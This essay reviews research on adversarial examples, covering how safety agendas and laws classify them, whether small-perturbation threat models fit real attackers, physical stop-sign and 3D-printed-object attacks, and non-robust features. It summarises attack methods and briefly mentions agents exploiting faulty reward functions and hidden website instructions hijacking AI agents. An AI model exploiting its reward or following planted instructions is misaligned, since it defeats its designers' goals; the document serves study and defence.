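In November 2017, DeepMind researchers included robustness to adversaries among the eight safety problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). They added it and three other problems to four from the 2016 list: side effects, reward hacking, distributional shift and safe exploration. They turned the eight problems into nine test environments, each a small grid that an agent moves through, and left out scalable oversight because it was harder to express as a grid.

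*AI Safety Gridworlds* sorts safety problems by comparing each environment's reward function R, which the agent observes, with its performance function R\*, which the agent does not observe and which measures what the designers want. If R and R\* differ, the problem is one of specification. If they are identical, the agent has the right goal but something else makes it hard to reach, and the problem is one of robustness. This rule does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it places adversaries under robustness.

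In the friend or foe environment, the agent enters one of three rooms and must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the green room, a friend has guessed the agent's next choice from its past choices and put the reward there. In the red room, a foe has made the same guess and put the reward in the other box. In the white room, chance decides. Let p be the probability that the agent picks the left box, q the probability that chance puts the reward there, and suppose that friend and foe both estimate p correctly:

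| Room | Chance of finding the reward | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Green (friend) | the larger of p and 1 − p | always pick the same box |
| Red (foe) | the smaller of p and 1 − p | pick each box half the time |
| White (chance) | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | always pick the likelier box |

An agent with a fixed habit always wins in the green room and never wins in the red one, where even the best strategy wins only half the time.

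Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each of the three rooms. A2C learned to randomise and came close to the best possible result in all three. Rainbow could not randomise directly. In the red room it learned to keep walking into a wall until one of the random moves built into its training carried it to a box. This worked reasonably well at first, but poorly once the training schedule had cut random moves to 1%.

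Both algorithms did far worse under distributional shift. In a test where a bridge over lava had moved by one cell, they scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average, in a game where the reward for reaching the goal is 50. The foe moves the reward and leaves the agent's observations alone, so the friend or foe environment does not test adversarial examples in the sense of the earlier experiments. The scores therefore don't show that adversaries are the easier problem. Leike and colleagues mention the earlier experiments, including the attacks on Atari policies, as a related line of research. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to these environments with language models, lists the friend or foe task under "Adversarial Robustness", a name still used for both problems.

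Leike and colleagues also tentatively concluded that specification should have higher priority than robustness in safety research. They reasoned that any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because becoming more robust will earn it more reward, but that it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

The argument holds for an agent that encounters attackers during training and can learn from the losses, but the Atari policies had never encountered one. It also does not cover errors in a learned reward function, which an agent gains by exploiting and has no reason to repair. The same weakness in a neural network is therefore a robustness problem when it affects the agent's perception and a specification problem when it affects the agent's reward.

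*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018), a follow-up by two DeepMind researchers, came closer to formally distinguishing an adversary from an ordinary change of conditions. It defined friendly and hostile environments by how far the environment can react to the agent's private strategy. On that definition, an environment is a foe if it can respond to the agent in ways that hurt it, even without malice.

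### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team divided technical AI safety into three areas in a post called *Building safe artificial intelligence*. Specification means defining what the system is for, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it in use. They put adversarial inputs under robustness, as a special case of distributional shift in which someone designs inputs to trick the system.

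This classification is simple and correct, since adversarial inputs do differ from the training data, but it plays down the fact that the attacker's inputs depend on the model. DeepMind's researchers were aware of this. In a post on making models meet stated requirements, DeepMind (2019) stressed the importance of evaluating models against strong attacks. The post placed adversarial robustness under testing whether a model is consistent with its specifications, although "specification" now meant a property to check, where it had earlier meant the choice of a goal.

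Policy researchers also adopted the three-part division. Rudner and Toner (2021) used it in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* to organise a series of briefs for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, named four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Schulman and Steinhardt had written the 2016 list with four others. The 2021 paper divided robustness into adversarial robustness and robustness to rare and extreme events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value.

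Hendrycks and colleagues still distinguish accidents from attacks, but they treat both as parts of a single problem. The part on adversaries opens by turning "from unpredictable accidents to carefully crafted and deceptive threats". It gives the example of neural networks that detect intruders or malware, which fail if adversaries learn to change their own behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues include the subject because attacks were outpacing defences. They also urge researchers to look beyond small perturbations, which repeats an earlier criticism.

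Another reason for putting the two halves together is that a system built to withstand the worst case an adversary can find may also withstand bad cases that arise by chance. They therefore suggest that researchers might unify the two areas, but they report no test of this idea.

Hendrycks and colleagues return to adversarial robustness under alignment, where they repeat the 2016 paper's argument that an agent may exploit errors in a learned reward function. They conclude that researchers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes. The 2016 paper had listed resistance to adversarial examples as one of ten possible remedies.

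"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) does not discuss the omission of adversarial examples from the 2016 list. It describes itself as a revised and expanded collection of problems, written "with the benefit of five years of hindsight", and names robustness among the themes that extend the 2016 list. That list had included distributional shift but not attacks on classifiers. The paper's example of a new problem is the unexpected abilities of large models, not adversarial examples. The later inclusion of adversarial examples could reflect a change of mind, a change in the evidence, or a wider definition of safety, and the paper does not show which.

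*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, treats adversarial vulnerability as a safety problem. It considers the possibility that even superintelligent systems will remain open to attack and might frequently exploit one another. But it favours research on alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components over research on removing the vulnerabilities, because machine learning researchers had already given adversarial robustness a great deal of attention and made only modest progress.

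### Reports, standards and law

Official documents are less consistent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapter on reliability, under malfunctions, covers unintended failures. A box in that chapter mentions failures that attackers cause on purpose, for instance by hiding instructions in a website that an AI agent reads, and refers readers to the chapter on cyberattacks, under malicious use. So the report counts such attacks as part of AI safety in the broad sense but separates them from malfunctions, much as the 2016 paper separated security from accidents.

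The separation is harder to maintain for remedies. In the reliability chapter, Bengio and colleagues recommend adversarial training to help models respond better to challenging inputs. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) presents layered safeguards as protection against both misuse and malfunction.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives adversarial robustness its own section in a chapter on building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems. It defines adversarial attacks as inputs optimised to make a system produce unsafe outputs, such as instructions for a crime. Classifying adversarial examples as a safety problem is much easier to defend under this definition, because the output itself is dangerous, whereas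 the typical failure in 2013 was a wrong label. The discussion of robustness testing also groups attacks by malicious users with unprecedented "black swan" events.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes adversarial examples in security terms. The March 2025 edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies them as evasion attacks, in which an attacker changes the input to a trained model, and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which tamper with training. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as different qualities of a trustworthy system and mentions adversarial examples under the second.

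Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. It sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its fourth paragraph covers robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its fifth covers cybersecurity and names adversarial examples alongside attempts to poison the training data. If the software misreads an application because of an unusual page layout, that looks like a robustness failure, but the same mistake looks like a cybersecurity failure if the applicant caused it by hiding text in the file to raise her score.

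The company that provides the system must meet both the robustness and the cybersecurity requirements whichever label applies, but the label can change the evidence it needs. Under Article 42, a system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. This presumption does not extend to robustness. Neither requirement specifies an ε, a set of attacks or a maximum failure rate, which leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

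For the most powerful general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, Article 55 of the Act instead requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of evaluating the model. It lists cybersecurity protection for the model and its infrastructure as a separate duty. This testing is meant to find dangers in the model's behaviour, which is closer to what OpenAI's researchers had in mind in 2017 than to Article 15.

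Responsibility is harder to assign when an attack comes through a third party's content. Bengio and colleagues point out that neither the user nor the developer controls a website with hidden instructions, and they list liability for harm caused by AI agents as an open problem for policymakers. Casper and colleagues write that developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share the work of managing such risks, and conclude that none of them can make an agent secure alone.

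## Do small-perturbation threat models describe real attackers?

Small-perturbation threat models mostly do not describe real attackers. Research on adversarial examples usually assumes an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Spammers, pirates and thieves choose their own inputs and rarely need to hide their changes. Five researchers at Google and Princeton made this argument at length in July 2018, and later evidence from deployed systems largely supports it. On the separate question of whether adversarial examples can work on a real road, the sceptics turned out to be wrong. By the end of 2017, researchers could make stop signs that fooled the standard object detectors, although the alterations were easy to see.

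### The standard rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers the research on defences had in mind. They found that well over fifty recent papers tested defences in nearly the same game, which they called the standard rules:

1. The defender trains a model f.
2. The attacker receives an input x, drawn at random from the data, with its correct label y.
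3. She adds a perturbation δ whose l_p norm is at most ε.
4. She wins if f(x + δ) differs from y or, in a stricter version, if it equals a particular wrong label.

The defence's score is its robust accuracy, the share of random inputs that the model still labels correctly after the attack. In many of these papers, the attacker knows the model's internals.

Gilmer and colleagues used the wide definition of an adversarial example. Under that definition, the limit ε is an extra assumption about the attacker, and it needs justification. The usual justification is that a person might notice a larger change.

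The l_p norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any l_p norm. Two altered pictures can also be the same l_2 distance from the original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. Raising ε doesn't help, because it allows more changes that people notice as well as more that they don't.

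Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that attackers need this kind of stealth. They proposed that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should name at least one real product or service facing an attacker who fits those rules. They exempted much of the older work on spam and malware, including a study of spam filters that limited the number of changes an attacker could make but gave a realistic reason for the limit.

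### Five kinds of attacker

They then sorted attackers by their freedom to choose what the model sees:

| Kind of attack | Who picks the starting point | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance | A copy that a person cannot tell from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance | Any altered copy that keeps the content, such as a picture of the same person |
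| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | Anything that looks or sounds real to a person |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | Anything that carries a required message or payload |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Anything at all |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to preserve its content. Software compares his stream with the copyrighted broadcast and may shut it down if they match. He must keep the fight watchable, but his viewers want the stream to stay up and will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues cite pirates who hid films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright checks. A harasser who posts a compromising photograph faces a similar constraint, because the picture must still clearly show the victim.

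For the non-suspicious attack, they imagined a group of people banned from an area. Cameras check every face against a list while guards watch for anything odd. The guards don't know the banned people by sight, but they make sure every face is visible. Any member of the group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a real face. Nobody compares the disguise with the face beneath it, so the size of the change doesn't matter.

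They also considered an advertisement that carries a hidden command for a voice assistant. This example only works if the attacker must avoid making a listener suspicious and the device does not confirm the command aloud.

Spam is the most familiar case of a content constraint. Spammers have to deliver an advertisement, but they can write the message or draw the image from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Malware authors have the same freedom as long as the program still does its damage.

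A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition has even more freedom, because nobody is watching and he can hold up anything to the camera. By 2018, hackers had claimed to have beaten the iPhone X's face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues "were unable to find a compelling example" of a real attack that requires an indistinguishable perturbation. Many attackers would benefit from a subtler change, because they could deny it more easily or use it for longer before being detected. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input, and the standard small-perturbation threat model excludes both options.

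They rejected several examples from the literature on similar grounds. One was a licence plate altered so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver has a reason to keep the plate looking normal, since the police may stop him for something else. However, people can review the photographs, and anyone fined by mistake can challenge the fine. A spray that overexposes the photograph, or fake mud, would defeat human reviewers as well.

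Another example was a cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The bank would reverse the payment as soon as a teller compared the image with the transaction, so ordinary forgery would probably work better.

A failed search doesn't prove that no such attacker exists. Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches and left open that a realistic case might exist. But they were asking for only one example, and they knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system.

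### Attacking without changing anything

Under the standard rules, an attacker can sometimes win by submitting the random input unaltered and hoping the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, after the unseen examples researchers use to measure a model's ordinary error rate. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it because they all made some ordinary errors. Many increased those errors, which made the attack more likely to succeed.

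Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of ordinary inputs, and an attacker draws inputs independently until the model gets one wrong. She needs 1/0.05 = 20 tries on average. The designers then add a defence against small perturbations, and the ordinary error rate rises to 13%. She now needs an average of 1/0.13, or about 8, tries. Her chance of success within ten tries rises from 40% to 75%.

The defended model may still be much harder to beat for an attacker who computes small perturbations, so whether the defence makes the system safer depends on what kind of attacker the system faces.

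The test set attack works only for an attacker who doesn't care which input is misclassified. A troll who wants to get something objectionable onto a social network can try different pictures until one gets past the filter, but a harasser who needs to post one particular photograph cannot. The attacker also needs repeated tries. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a website might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, in which case the chances of success are just the error rates, 5% and 13%.

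People have done something close to the test set attack for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Twitter users with no apparent expertise in machine learning fooled it with ordinary objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and with a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a strong defence against an attacker with more freedom. They used a handwritten-digit classifier that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had made robust to l_∞ changes of up to 0.3 through adversarial training. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded.

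In the new test, the attacker had to leave the digit readable but could make any change to the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps away from a bright one. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, without any knowledge of the model or its training data. It needed a median of six queries to find an error.

A larger ε would not have solved this problem. The altered digits were so far from the originals in every l_p norm that a limit wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, which should get other labels. The defence did what its designers claimed, but it did not protect against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible. That is the most restricted kind of attacker for which Gilmer and colleagues had found a realistic example.

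### Goodfellow's dissent and the 7.1% figure

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it in a separate subsection. His co-authors had suggested that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow replied that this volume is irrelevant in most cases. He argued that ordinary users are affected by how often they run into errors, while security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models.

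The fast gradient sign method illustrates his point. It computes a specific altered copy of each input. Together these copies take up no volume in the input space, so a random search would practically never hit one. But an attacker who knows the gradient can compute them directly, and on most undefended models she will almost certainly find an error.

Goodfellow's objection is a good one against using the ordinary error rate as a general measure of security. A model's mistakes on unaltered inputs are scattered, and an attacker has to find them by trial and error, whereas a gradient attack works on nearly any input and often transfers to models the attacker has never seen. But the objection does not justify the limit ε. The background attack on digits was also predictable, since it worked every time, and it was not bound by the limit.

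Goodfellow also argued that designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack by estimating the conditions in which they will use the model, since it is too optimistic to assume there will never be an attacker and too pessimistic to assume there will always be one. His example was his own paper, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which trained an ImageNet classifier to produce similar scores for a photograph and its adversarial copy. Under the strongest attack tried in the paper, with an l_∞ limit of 16/255, the classifier labelled 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly, to 72%.

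Let a be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. The model's overall accuracy is then

(1 − a) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + a × (accuracy under attack)

The defence gains accuracy under attack and loses some on clean inputs. It breaks even when the two effects cancel out, which happens at

a = loss / (loss + gain)

In a plot by Kannan and colleagues, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduced, the defended and undefended models do equally well when 7.1% of inputs come from an attacker. A designer who expects a smaller share would do better with the undefended model. Since the defense gains 27.2 percentage points on attacked inputs, the break-even share implies that it loses roughly two points on clean photographs. In the same plot, ordinary adversarial training was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

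The 7.1% figure relies on the assumptions that attackers follow the standard rules and that all errors are equally harmful. The second assumption is false for a spam filter, since blocking an important email does more harm than letting an advertisement through.

It also relies on an attack that stopped after ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a similar attack for up to 1,000 steps on the publicly released version of the defended model, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the model behind the plot was equally weak, the defence barely improved accuracy under attack and would not be worth using, whatever the share of attackers. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own numbers came from different, unreleased models.

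### Can an altered stop sign fool a car?

Perhaps the most common example in papers on defences is a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether anyone could make such a sign work. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that printed adversarial images could fool a classifier through a phone camera, but they photographed them from close up and roughly straight on, while a moving car sees a sign from changing distances and angles.

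In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed stop signs from a car and altered the images to fool YOLO, a network that finds and labels the objects in a scene. They allowed large changes, up to a fifth of the brightness range for the fast gradient sign method, and printed the results on A4 paper. From half a metre away, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

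They then attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless somebody found a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

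The paper's evidence was weaker than its title suggests. YOLO missed most of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so an attack could not lower the detection rate much further. Nor did attacks always weaken with distance. When the fast gradient sign method was used against a traffic sign classifier, the detection rate for altered signs was 70% of the rate for clean ones at half a metre and only 23% at 1.5 metres. Most importantly, none of the paper's attacks accounted for changes in viewpoint.

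Other researchers soon designed attacks that did. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had the attacker choose a range of conditions in advance, such as different distances, rotations, lighting and camera noise. Let t be one such transformation, x the original object and x' the altered one. The attacker looks for the x' that maximises the average, over many random choices of t, of

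log P(target label | t(x')) − λ × distance between t(x') and t(x)

The first term rewards patterns that the classifier mislabels after the transformation. The second penalises visible changes, and the attacker sets λ according to how much she cares about appearance. At each step of the search, she samples transformations and follows the average gradient.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times. The researchers had full access to the classifier. They found that fooling it from a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger perturbation, so an attack that has to work in the physical world is hard to keep within a small ε.

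Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered a real stop sign. They computed which parts of the sign most affected the classifier's answer and designed black and white stickers for those areas, shaped to look like graffiti so that people would ignore them. To make the stickers work outdoors, they used photographs of signs taken under varying conditions as well as simulated changes. The classifier gave the label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. But they had built the classifier themselves, and it received images already cropped to the sign.

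Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) focused on the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to how the systems work. A classifier receives a picture of a sign and names it, but a detector has to find the sign first. The box it draws is seldom accurate, so an adversarial pattern has to work at various positions within the box. Cropping each image tightly to the sign had also removed much of the effect of distance and angle. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

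Within two months, in December 2017, three of the four sceptics published a method that fooled both detectors (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). They reported that it also produced physical objects that worked, although it needed large perturbations. In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, presented stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was very close, probably too late for a car to brake safely. The stickers were designed for YOLO but also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames.

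In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a poster covering the whole sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. Lu and colleagues had proposed a majority vote over frames as a safeguard, but this tends to fail when most of the frames are wrong. Self-driving cars can use more elaborate methods to track objects from frame to frame. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking made attacks harder but didn't stop them.

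The sceptics were wrong about what is possible, but this evidence doesn't support the standard small-perturbation threat model, because the stickers and posters are plainly visible. They count as small only under the l_0 norm, since they cover a limited part of the sign, and even then ε has to be large.

Gilmer and colleagues asked why an attacker would bother with small perturbations. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. None of this requires any knowledge of machine learning, and no classifier can recognize a missing sign. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down and some junctions never had one. They also have to prepare for pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them.

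This argument is strong for an attacker who just wants to cause a crash. It is weaker for one who wants automated cars to fail without human drivers noticing anything wrong, since people will report and repair a fallen sign sooner than one with a few stickers on it. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety can strengthen an attack. But this attacker only needs stickers that pass for graffiti, so the attack is non-suspicious rather than indistinguishable.

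### What attackers of deployed systems do

Some of the people who made the altered stop signs later reached similar conclusions about small perturbations. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues tried to break deployed machine learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They concluded that the kind of adversarial example most papers study was not a significant concern for such systems. Most of the relevant attackers cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input, and they are free to make larger ones. Simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop.

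The weaknesses they found often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If the first model failed to reject an invalid input, the later ones received data they were not designed to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that attacks rarely succeeded on the first try, even when the attacker knew everything about the system. They therefore suggested cutting off users who submit several bad inputs. In the earlier example of the test set attack, a limit of three tries would keep the attacker's chance of success to 14% against the model with 5% error and 34% against the one with 13%, as long as she could not open another account.

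One of their findings partly supports the early doubts about stop signs. When they attacked systems that process video, a physical adversarial example would work in some frames and fail in others. They proposed treating this inconsistency as a sign of an attack.

Security companies and social networks have more experience with real attackers. Researchers from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence contributed to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The paper argues that attackers who get past machine learning systems mostly do so by guesswork and simple tricks. One of its case studies examines pages that had confused a commercial detector of phishing websites, and reports a lack of evidence of adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

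Another of their case studies, on spam at Facebook, shows why a computed attack can be impractical. Papers on evading spam filters tend to assume that a single classifier reads the content and that the sender learns immediately whether the message was blocked. Facebook's system has many parts, and users of such systems may not learn whether anything has happened to a post, or may learn only after a long delay. An attacker who needs thousands of prompt answers to work out her next change will struggle to get them.

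The research had paid little attention to such conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% evaluated only neural networks, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on standard benchmark datasets. Apruzzese and colleagues did see more papers about attackers who ignore the model and target other parts of the system.

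They also collected surveys of the people who build and protect these systems. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies and found that most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about tampering with training data. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?" The research firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022, but practitioners still treated these threats as a low priority that year.

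The surveys are weaker evidence than the case studies because they record what defenders worry about rather than what attackers do. A developer who has never thought about securing a model is unlikely to notice a subtle attack on it. The surveys are also at least four years old.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who gave an economic reason for the low priority of adversarial examples. He said the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern in common, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common. His reasoning suggests that computed attacks could become more attractive to criminals if companies stopped the simpler ones.

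Kevin Eykholt, first author on the stop sign paper, has since criticised the assumptions behind published attacks in general. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examined an attack on software for detecting suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who knew the software's internals and could make innocent-looking requests to hide a forbidden one.

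In the more modest version of this attack, the attacker knew only part of the week's access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that this part still contained about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140 a week. Realistically, only someone with the access of the hospital's IT staff could know that much, and that person could bypass the software entirely. Eykholt and colleagues said that the paper describing this attack was typical of the field. They argued that defenders should look for attackers' preparations, such as bursts of strange queries, instead of requiring the model to withstand every attack on its own.

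The driving example is still popular. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a review of a decade of research, describes perturbations that people cannot see as "a huge risk" for automated driving. The stop sign experiments support the narrower claim that visible, carefully designed patterns can make a detector miss a sign.

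## Why might small perturbations matter even without a realistic attacker?

Small perturbations can matter without a realistic attacker because they are an easy way to show that a classifier makes obvious mistakes. Experiments from 2019 suggest that some of these mistakes come from patterns in the data that classifiers use and people cannot see. Researchers also hoped that a defence against small perturbations would work against other kinds of attack, but this has mostly not happened, and training a model harder against one kind of perturbation can make it weaker against others.

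### A proof that obvious mistakes exist

In March 2019, Catherine Olsson, who had worked on adversarial examples at Google Brain, published the essay *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*. She thought adversarial examples deserved serious concern but found most of the usual reasons for worrying about them "overly literal". She was concerned about small perturbations as a proof of concept that a certain kind of failure exists, whether or not anyone would cause it on purpose. When she announced the essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, she wrote that machine learning experts usually know the difference between an unsolved problem and a realistic threat, but that journalists and policymakers often miss it.

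Suppose a system's safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake. The claim that it never will covers every input a person could label without hesitation, so a single counterexample refutes it. A small perturbation that causes such a mistake is a counterexample even if real attackers don't use small perturbations.

Ordinary errors also refute the claim, but one advantage of small perturbations is that they leave no doubt about the right answer. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that people do badly on parts of the standard benchmarks, which include obscure classes such as the dhole, a wild dog. It is therefore unclear whether mislabelling a dhole is an obvious mistake, but a model clearly makes one when it recognises a photograph and then mislabels a copy that looks the same.

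Perturbations also expose mistakes in models that make none on ordinary test images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) reports that standard methods can tell birds from bicycles with perfect accuracy on images like those in the training set, but that models of the time consistently made confident mistakes on subtly altered images.

Olsson's argument is sound but narrow. Few designers promise that a classifier will never make an obvious mistake. Most can accept rare failures, and proving that failures exist doesn't show how rare they are. The argument matters more where one model has to check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that most schemes for aligning advanced AI rely on such helper models.

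A model that fails the small-perturbation test certainly makes obvious mistakes, but one that passes may still make them elsewhere. For example, Madry's digit classifier withstood every attack within its perturbation limit, but Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by changing the background.

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the bird-and-bicycle paper, made a similar case in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example was an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He said this was no real threat, but that it pointed to something fundamental, which is how easy it is to make machine learning models perform arbitrarily badly.

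### Patterns that people cannot see

Goodfellow compared image classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested a specific version of this idea. The researchers claimed that ordinary image collections contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the correct label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

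A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of each image.

Suppose an ear-shaped pattern has a strength of +0.5 in every dog picture and −0.5 in every cat picture, while a faint texture has a strength of +0.01 in dogs and −0.01 in cats. After scaling, both features equal +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so they are equally useful. If an attacker can shift each unscaled strength by up to 0.02, the ear pattern in a dog picture can fall only to 0.48, or 0.96 after scaling, which still indicates a dog. The texture can fall to −0.01, or −1 after scaling, which indicates a cat.

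To find out whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nothing else could help:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier labels it t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.
5. Train a new classifier on the stored images and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

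To a person, the stored images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. In one version, the researchers chose the label t at random, so the visible content gave almost no information about it. In the other, t depended on the original class, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats, for instance. The visible content was then misleading, because a classifier that relied on it would call every dog in the test set a cat.

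| Training set | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, would be right 10% of the time. The new classifiers learned to recognise real dogs even though none of the training pictures labelled "dog" showed one. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also helps classify unaltered photographs.

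Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They took an adversarially trained model and, for each training image x, adjusted an unrelated image until it produced similar activations to x in the model's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image x's label. Ordinary training on these images, without adversarial examples, produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the vulnerability depends partly on the data, not just on the training method.

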